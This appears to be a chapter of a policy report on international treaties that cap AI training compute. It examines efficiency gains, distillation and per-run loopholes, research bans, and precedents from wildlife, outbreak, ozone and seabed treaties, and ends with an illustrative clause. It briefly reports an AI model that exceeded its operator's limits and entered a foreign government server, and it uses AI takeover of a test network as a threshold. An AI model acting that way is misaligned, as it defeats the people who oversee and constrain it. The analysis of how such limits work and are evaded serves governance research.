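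Suppose two governments agree on a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and leave it unchanged for two years. If efficiency triples each year, a legal training run will then achieve as much as one nine times its size could at the start. Researchers call this larger figure effective compute. The table adds two faster, assumed rates, 6 and 16 times a year, to show how much the result depends on the rate. Such rates are plausible, because another jump as big as the transformer, on top of the usual tripling, would multiply effective compute by about 65 in two years, or roughly eightfold a year.

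| Yearly gain in efficiency | Effective compute of a legal 10²⁴ run after two years | Limit that would cancel the gain | Time for 16 H100s to reach that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 3 times | 9 × 10²⁴ (9-fold) | 1.1 × 10²³ | 80 days |
| 6 times | 3.6 × 10²⁵ (36-fold) | 2.8 × 10²² | 20 days |
| 16 times | 2.6 × 10²⁶ (256-fold) | 3.9 × 10²¹ | 3 days |

If efficiency tripled each year, then after about 18 months a developer could legally train a new model as capable as gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. At the two faster rates, it would take 11 months or 7 months. If efficiency grew sixfold each year, then after two years a legal training run would be equivalent to one using more than the 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP that OpenAI used for GPT-4.

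Progress is less smooth than these figures suggest. The figures show what would happen if a treaty limited only compute and left researchers free to look for better methods.

### Abilities that the count leaves out

Developers can also improve a model after its main training run. By mid-2025 they had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and had released many of them for anyone to download. No treaty could recall those copies, so the draft bans further training of an older model above 10²³ FLOP. But this limit applies to each run, and the definitions do not specify whether successive runs on the same model are counted together. Ten runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP would use nine times the limit in total. Inspectors would notice, because any run above 10²² FLOP needs approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, but they would have to decide for themselves whether earlier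 runs count. The EU avoids this gap by counting cumulative compute.

A model can also do better if its user runs it with more compute, letting it reason for longer or make many attempts and keep the best. This does not count as training, because the model does not change. Two governments with identical models could therefore get quite different capabilities from them if one had a hundred times as many chips to run them on.

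Scher and colleagues acknowledge that limiting how people use existing models would require more invasive checks than limiting training. They thought this was tolerable in August 2025 because the models of the time did not obviously seem able to advance AI research much. That judgement is now out of date, since by October 2026 OpenAI estimated that its agents completed nearly half of its two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. A data centre running only permitted models could now do some of the research that the draft is meant to prevent.

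Finally, a small model can learn from a larger one's answers. Suppose a company uses 5 × 10²³ FLOP to train a model on millions of solutions written by a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The new model gets some of the benefit of a training run 100 times larger but stays well within the limit. The draft defines a training run as a process that adjusts a model's own parameters, so the compute used to write the solutions would not seem to count.

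A treaty could count the larger model's compute as well. Similarly, under the EU's guidelines, a smaller version of a model that qualifies as general-purpose also qualifies. This approach works when one company makes both models, but if a developer trained its model on answers collected from a rival's public chatbot, inspectors would have to work out where millions of pages of text came from.

Baker and colleagues conclude that, in general, proving a model stayed under a limit on computing operations does not prove that the limit addresses the danger.

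### Set it low, then lower it

Scher and colleagues anticipate much of this. Their first answer is to set the limit well below the point of danger. They don't expect a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP to be dangerous with 2025 methods, which leaves some room for those methods to improve. Other drafters leave less room. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals whose outright bans start at thresholds ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. If efficiency triples each year, that thousandfold difference equals about six years of progress.

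The second answer is to lower the limit as methods improve. The head of the draft's technical body could do this immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it, and either the United States or China could veto approval. A government whose companies were doing well under the old limit would have a reason to veto it. Drafters could instead have the limit fall by a set factor each year unless both governments agreed to stop it.

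Even if the limit were lowered on schedule, it would become harder to enforce. If efficiency tripled each year, then after two years 16 unmonitored chips could reach the lowered limit in 80 days. To bring that time back up to two years, inspectors would have to track every group of two or more chips. If efficiency instead grew sixfold each year, they would have to track single chips. Scher and colleagues concede that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued, and that governments might be unable to monitor them and should not want to.

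They therefore need their third answer, a ban on research that makes training more efficient. If the ban cut the yearly efficiency gain from 3-fold to 1.2-fold (an invented figure), the effective compute of a legal training run would grow only 1.4-fold over two years. A compute limit could then last for years without much adjustment. But the ban has to specify which research it forbids.

### Which research "advances toward" superintelligence?

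The draft restricts research that would "materially advance" toward artificial superintelligence or undermine verification. It defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It calls this definition operational, but nobody can run that test. For training runs, the agreement would avoid the problem by assuming that anyone who trained a model beyond the limits without permission was trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors would need to check only the amount of computation. The same approach would not work for research, because ideas cannot be measured in FLOP.

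The draft lists four kinds of restricted research. Two are fairly clear and cover advances in making AI chips and the design of faster or more efficient ones, which would make a secret data centre easier to hide. In Canfil's terms, these categories are general, since a new chip design plainly falls within them. A third covers methods of spreading training across many sites, but only if they would allow someone to develop superintelligence outside monitored facilities or were designed to evade the limits.

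The fourth matters most for the arithmetic above, and it is vague. It covers better ways of training general-purpose AI that would "significantly" increase capabilities toward superintelligence or "dramatically" reduce the compute required. Few people would call a 10 per cent saving in compute dramatic. But ten such savings in a row would cut the total by almost two-thirds, about a year of progress at the usual rate, and a laboratory could defend each one separately.

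The draft also exempts research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, as long as it does not advance "general cognitive capabilities". But a medical research team that wants a model to read long stretches of DNA might invent a method that also helps chatbots read long documents, and the researchers may not know this until they have published. The conventions on chemical and biological weapons avoid this difficulty by basing their prohibitions on an item's purpose, but a similar rule for AI research would leave the team's method legal.

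The drafters sensibly give governments help in interpreting these words. A Research Controls division, with a representative from each party, would sort restricted research into work that governments must monitor and work they must prohibit. It would also answer researchers' questions about the boundary and revise the definitions as the field changed. In Kaplow's terms, the division would be an adjudicator that gives the standard its content, and researchers could learn much of that content before they acted. Scher and colleagues compare the division to the American officials who decide, under a 1946 law, which nuclear information is secret. But those officials answer to one government, whereas either the United States or China could veto changes to the draft's definitions.

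Another part of the draft works better because it lists what is allowed. Training runs above 10²² FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list, so inspectors could reject unfamiliar code without deciding whether it was dangerous. The list would not cover smaller experiments, so a developer could try out a new method at 10²¹ FLOP without telling anyone. Sixteen chips can do that much computation in about 17 hours.

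Inspectors would have to watch people to monitor research that needs little compute. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough that inspectors could plausibly interview and keep track of them. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and many millions know the basics.

A government could try to evade the ban by running a large efficiency programme and describing it as medical research, much as Japan described its whaling as science. Inspectors could borrow the International Court of Justice's test from the whaling case and ask whether the programme's design was reasonable for its stated aims. That would expose a cancer project that employed 300 experts in training language models and no oncologists, but inspectors would find it much harder to judge a project that employed 20 of each.

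## Can an agreement be signed first and its thresholds defined later?

The parties to the climate convention signed first and took 18 years to agree on a temperature limit, and that limit still did not set each country's share of the emissions cuts. Treaties on wildlife, disease outbreaks and the ozone layer have been more successful at defining thresholds later. Negotiators have worked for years on thresholds for deep-sea mining and have not finished.

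### Endangered species

The 1973 Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species bans most commercial trade in species "threatened with extinction", but does not define the phrase. At their first meeting, in Bern in 1976, the parties adopted loose criteria for listing a species. These ranked the kinds of evidence a government could offer, from repeated population surveys down to reports of heavy trade, but gave no population size below which a species counted as threatened. The parties also made it much harder to remove a species from the list than to add one.

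Southern African governments considered their elephant herds healthy, so they came to resent the Bern criteria after the parties banned the ivory trade in 1989. They pressed for more objective tests, and in 1994 the parties adopted biological criteria with numerical guidelines.

| Biological criterion | Guideline adopted in 1994 |
|---|---|
| Small population | Fewer than 5,000 individuals |
| Restricted range | Less than 10,000 square kilometres |
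| Marked decline | A fall of at least 50 per cent in five years or two generations, whichever is longer |

A species needs to meet only one criterion, though the first two have extra conditions. Suppose an antelope population with a ten-year generation falls from 100,000 to 49,000 in 20 years. The antelope is not rare, but it meets the guideline for decline. The parties called each figure a guideline, "not a threshold", because 5,000 whales and 5,000 beetles are in very different situations. They revised the figures in 2004 without renegotiating the convention.

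The numbers left less room to dispute whether a species was in danger, but governments still did not have to act. Listing requires a two-thirds vote. In 2010 Monaco proposed banning trade in Atlantic bluefin tuna, and most members of an expert panel convened by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization thought the fish met the criteria. The parties rejected the proposal by 68 votes to 20. A government that loses a vote can also enter a reservation and keep trading, as Japan has done for several whales. Eyal Frank and David Wilcove reported in *Science* in 2019 that 28 per cent of the 958 species they studied, all threatened by international trade, had no protection under the convention.

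### Four questions about an outbreak

Until 2007, the International Health Regulations required governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. When SARS, a new disease, spread to more than two dozen countries in 2003, the regulations did not require any government to report it. The World Health Organization's members then adopted new regulations, which took effect in 2007 and bound every member that did not reject them in time.

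The new regulations still list a few diseases, such as smallpox, that a government must always report. For other events, officials answer four questions:

1. Is the public health impact serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

A government that answers yes to two of the questions must notify the organisation within 24 hours of its assessment. If a hospital admits 12 people with a severe pneumonia that no laboratory can identify, the answers to the first two questions are yes, so officials must report it and don't have to work out first whether it will spread.

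All four questions contain a vague term, so countries could easily disagree about how to answer each one. Haustein and colleagues tested this in a 2011 study in the *Bulletin of the World Health Organization*. They asked the national offices responsible for notification to judge ten fictitious events, and 74 per cent replied. For the five events that an expert panel thought notifiable, a median of 82 per cent of the offices agreed with the panel. For the other five, the median was only 51 per cent, so many offices would have reported events that the panel thought they need not.

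Over-reporting is probably the better error for an early warning system. But the officials in the study judged fictitious outbreaks, which put no tourism or exports at risk, so the study cannot show how governments behave when reporting is expensive. The regulations partly address this by letting the organisation collect unofficial reports and ask the government to respond within 24 hours. The nuclear notification convention has no similar check, which helped Russia keep denying the ruthenium leak.

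The United States and China could use this format for their AI incident channel. Officials might ask whether a model exceeded the limits its operator had set, whether it reached a system in another country, whether that country could mistake the event for an attack, and whether it could happen again before the developer fixed the cause. At least two of the answers would have been yes for the OpenAI model that entered an Australian government server, and nobody would have had to decide whether the incident was "serious".

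### Tightening the ozone rules by vote

The Montreal Protocol originally required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 its parties changed this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. They made both changes through "adjustments", which apply to chemicals the Protocol already controls.

The parties first try to agree on an adjustment by consensus. If they fail, they can adopt it by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. It then binds every party, including those that voted against it, about six months after the official notice, and no parliament has to ratify it. No single country can block an adjustment. In practice the parties have always reached consensus, but the possibility of losing a vote gives governments more reason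 to compromise.

Adding a new chemical takes longer because it requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. In 2016, the parties agreed to control HFCs, a group of refrigerants that warm the climate, and the United States ratified the amendment in 2022. The Protocol also requires expert panels to review the science and technology at least every four years, so many governments have already examined the evidence for proposals to tighten the controls.

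The adjustment procedure worked in favourable conditions. Chemical companies were developing substitutes for CFCs, and a fund helped poorer countries pay for them. The procedure could not have made governments willing to act, but it let them act quickly once they were.

### "Serious harm" on the seabed

The International Seabed Authority regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. Under the law of the sea convention, its governing Council can refuse or halt mining to prevent "serious harm" to the marine environment, but the convention does not define the term. The Authority's rules for exploration define it as a "significant adverse change" but do not define "significant". DOSI, a network of deep-sea scientists, argues that without defined thresholds nobody can demonstrate that mining has caused serious harm.

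According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026), delegates drafting the rules for commercial mining agreed in March 2025 to refer to preventing "harmful effects" instead of "serious harm". The new phrase also needs a definition, even though it sounds stricter, and the Council's power to halt mining still depends on "serious harm".

The Council asked for binding numerical thresholds in November 2022. The experts' draft, the International Seabed Authority's *Development of environmental threshold values* (2026), appeared in August 2026. It divides the area around a mine into three zones. Damage may be irreversible in the innermost zone and is clear but probably reversible in the middle one. Changes in the outermost zone stay within the range of natural variation. Measurable changes in marine life, such as the share of a population affected, would mark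 the boundaries.

The experts could not agree on how to set these boundaries for toxic metals. Some preferred existing water-quality guidelines, which can aim to protect 95 or 99 per cent of species but were written for coastal waters. Others preferred a formula based on natural conditions at the site:

limit = average concentration + *n* × standard deviation

If a metal averages 10 units with a standard deviation of 2 (invented figures), the limit is 14 when *n* is 2 and 16 when *n* is 3. The experts acknowledged that science cannot yet determine *n*, and that the resulting limits may be too close together for instruments to distinguish. The formula would produce an exact number, but somebody would still have to decide how much contamination to accept. According to the draft's closing remarks, thresholds also depend on economic, social and political values.

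The International Seabed Authority gave governments and others until 2 November to comment in its consultation on thresholds, according to its web page *Development of Environmental Threshold Values*. The responsible commission is expected to make its recommendation to the Council in 2027, according to Ocean News' *International Seabed Authority’s Legal & Technical Commission Advances Contractor Oversight*. The wider mining rules are also unfinished. In March the Authority's Secretary-General hoped to complete them by the end of 2026, according to Grist's *Indigenous rights, the environment, and international law*, but the Research Institute for Sustainability's *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026) reports that the talks will continue into 2027.

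Some of the delay comes from missing data, because few scientists have studied how deep-sea animals respond to mining. But the Council also has to adopt the mining rules by consensus, so any of its 36 members can delay them. By July 2026, 46 countries wanted a moratorium or a pause, and unfinished rules are not much of a problem for them.

The negotiators have already missed one deadline for finishing the rules. In 2021 the island state of Nauru invoked a clause that gave the Authority two years to complete them. TRT World's *UN to accept applications from firms that want to mine ocean's floor* reports that from 9 July 2023 companies could apply to mine even if the rules were unfinished, but that the Council was still debating whether it could delay approving their applications. As of August 2026, the Authority had authorised no commercial mining.

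Impatient companies have found another route, which becomes more attractive the longer the Authority takes. The United States, which never joined the convention, has created its own permits for mining the international seabed, according to Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026). In July 2026, the United States told the Authority's members that it had so far only announced receiving applications.

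### What helped

The treaties with better results all gave some body the job of preparing a decision, and none let a single government block it.

| Treaty | Can one government block a change? | What sets the pace? | What happens without agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife trade | No, but it can opt out | Regular meetings | The species keeps its current status |
| Outbreak reporting | No, but it can reject the new rules | A deadline for rejecting them | New rules bind those that stay silent |
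| Ozone | No | Expert reviews at least every four years | Existing cuts continue |
| Seabed mining | Yes | A two-year deadline, missed in 2023 | No commercial mining so far |

The default in the last column also affects who gains from delay. An undefined threshold is much more useful for evasion if the activity can continue until somebody defines it. Traders could keep selling any species not yet on the list while "threatened with extinction" was loosely defined. Mining companies have a reason to want a definition of "serious harm", because they cannot mine under the Authority's rules while its meaning is unsettled.

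### Technical bodies for AI

MIRI's governance team has published its draft AI treaty in two versions that differ on who votes. Scher and colleagues' version starts with a council of two, the United States and China. The other version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on If Anyone Builds It, the website for a book that argues superintelligence would kill everyone. Its council has the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected members, each with one vote and no veto. In both versions, the technical staff can change the compute limit in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. In the 15-member council, a simple majority would be enough.

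The larger council would be less prone to deadlock, but Washington and Beijing would be harder to persuade to join. The United States would have to accept that eight other countries could lower the limit on its companies. American courts might also refuse to enforce a lowered limit. In 2006 a federal appeals court ruled that decisions the Montreal Protocol's parties had made after ratification were not enforceable American law.

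Governments can also disable a body by blocking appointments to it. The World Trade Organization's highest tribunal has been unable to hear appeals since 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of its judges. The 15-member council needs a two-thirds vote to appoint the head of the technical staff, so six members could keep the post empty. Drafters could prevent this with a rule that the previous head stays in office until the council agrees on a successor.

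Both versions put their numbers in the main text, but the online annotations suggest that a real treaty might keep such details elsewhere, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does. That treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, which are inspections to check that they are not diverting nuclear material into weapons, but it does not specify how much missing material should worry an inspector. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses a planning figure of 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly what a country would need for a first bomb, allowing for waste.

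Keeping the figure out of the treaty makes it easier to change, but the agency has used 8 kilograms since the 1970s. Critics have long argued that this is too high, since the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms and later designs need less. The EU has also been slow to update its compute figure. Drafters should therefore give the technical body both the power to change a number and a deadline for reviewing it.

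### When should a limit end?

A compute limit also needs a rule for raising it, since most of its supporters want development to resume once that is safe. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviewed how earlier treaties on weapons, the climate and the ozone layer end, and found that none specified what would count as achieving its purpose and allow it to lapse. Their provisions for ending mostly covered states that wanted to leave early.

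Finke grades possible conditions by how well they track the danger, how easily others can verify them, how much freedom they leave governments and whether earlier treaties have used them successfully. A fixed end date is easy to verify but only weakly related to whether AI has become safe. Progress in safety research and in society's preparedness tracks the danger best but is harder to verify. An absence of AI accidents is easy to check, but a government that wanted to keep the limit could cause one. Safe use of today's models would also be weak evidence that stronger ones are safe.

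No condition for raising the limit scores well on every criterion, so Finke would let the parties sign first and define the condition later. A new organisation would have five years to propose terms covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and harm to society. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. The ozone treaties are a partial precedent, because governments signed a general convention in 1985 and added binding cuts two years later. But AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thins, so Finke would impose the limit at the start and postpone only the conditions for raising it.

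This approach is sensible, but letting the limit expire by default is risky. If the parties agree on neither the terms nor an extension, the limit ends, so a government that wants to resume training only has to keep disagreeing until the five years are up. Developers could also use the final year to buy chips and prepare. If the limit instead stayed in force until the parties agreed on terms, a government that feared AI could keep it forever by refusing to agree. Drafters could reduce both risks by letting a two-thirds majority extend the limit for a year at a time.

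Finke would also let a party leave with four months' notice after "extraordinary events". Finke bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months, so that the parties could respond if an outsider starts to catch up. But "extraordinary events" is an undefined threshold. The United States used the same phrase to leave the ABM Treaty, and many governments still dispute North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

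### An illustrative clause

The following clause is an illustration with placeholder figures, and none of these sources proposed it. It covers model release because a ban on training would need the inspections already described.

> **Illustrative clause**
>
> 1. No Party shall allow the release of an AI model that would enable people who could not otherwise do so to cause mass deaths or disable essential services.
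>
> 2. The Parties shall presume that a model falls under paragraph 1 if it exceeds either figure in the Technical Annex.
>
> 3. To rebut the presumption, the developer's home Party must give the Technical Body access to the model and show that the model, with its safeguards on, does not fall under paragraph 1. The developer shall not release the model until the Technical Body agrees. A Party that objects to a model below both figures must prove that it falls under paragraph 1.
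>
> 4. The Technical Body shall propose revised figures by 1 March and 1 September each year. They take effect after 30 days unless two-thirds of the Parties reject them. If the Technical Body misses a date, the compute figure falls by 42 per cent.
>
> *Technical Annex.* (a) 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, including the compute of any model whose answers the developer used for training. (b) One successful takeover of the reference network in 20 attempts, using the best setup that any Party has submitted.

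Paragraph 1 covers dangers that nobody has thought to test for, just as the general-purpose criterion covers new poisons. Unlike that criterion, it does not depend on anyone's intent. The annex gives inspectors something to count. A developer that used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a weather-prediction model could rebut the presumption fairly easily, while one that used 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a hacking tool could still be covered under the second figure.

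The 42 per cent cut assumes that the compute developers need for the same ability falls to a third each year, since two cuts reduce the limit to about a third. If the Technical Body missed its March date, the limit would fall to 5.8 × 10²⁴ without a vote. A government that wanted a looser limit would have a reason to help the body meet its dates.

The clause has several problems. "Mass deaths" has borderline cases, so the first disputes about it would be hard to settle. A model that took over the network in 5 per cent of attempts would go undetected in the second test about a third of the time. The clause does not cover a model that a company or an army keeps for its own use. The most powerful countries would also have to accept figures that they could not block alone, and neither the United States nor China has shown any sign of doing so.

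### A body that is always late

The Technical Body could meet every deadline and still be too slow, because AI may improve faster than a committee can study it, propose a figure and wait for governments to respond. On METR's trend, the length of the tasks that AI models can complete doubles every 131 days. The table shows how much that length would grow during different delays if the trend continued.

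| Delay | Example | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Notice period in the illustrative clause | 1.2-fold |
| 6 months | A Montreal adjustment taking effect | 2.6-fold |
| 5 years | Finke's first phase, or the seabed thresholds from 2022 to 2027 | About 16,000-fold |

The last figure is not a forecast, and a working compute limit should slow the growth. But tests can become outdated within months, as Anterola and colleagues' 32-step network attack did. Gathering evidence also takes time. METR's investigation of Anthropic lasted 11 weeks, and on the same trend, task lengths would grow by half in that time.

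This objection is strongest against an agreement that starts with an undefined phrase and no interim limit. The leaders who signed the Call for Control propose to create an institution first and act when models cross "capability thresholds". If that institution took as long as the seabed experts did, companies could train and release several generations of models in the meantime. If the agreement started with a low compute limit, as Finke assumes, a slow institution would mostly delay useful models. That delay would also do harm and tempt governments to leave, but the institution would have more time.

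An interim limit would still weaken as training methods improved. Automatic cuts to the limit can keep up with steady progress, but not with a sudden jump like the transformer, which saved as much compute as nearly two years of ordinary progress. Only an emergency power would be fast enough to respond to such a jump, and the technical staff could use it only if they learned of the discovery in time.
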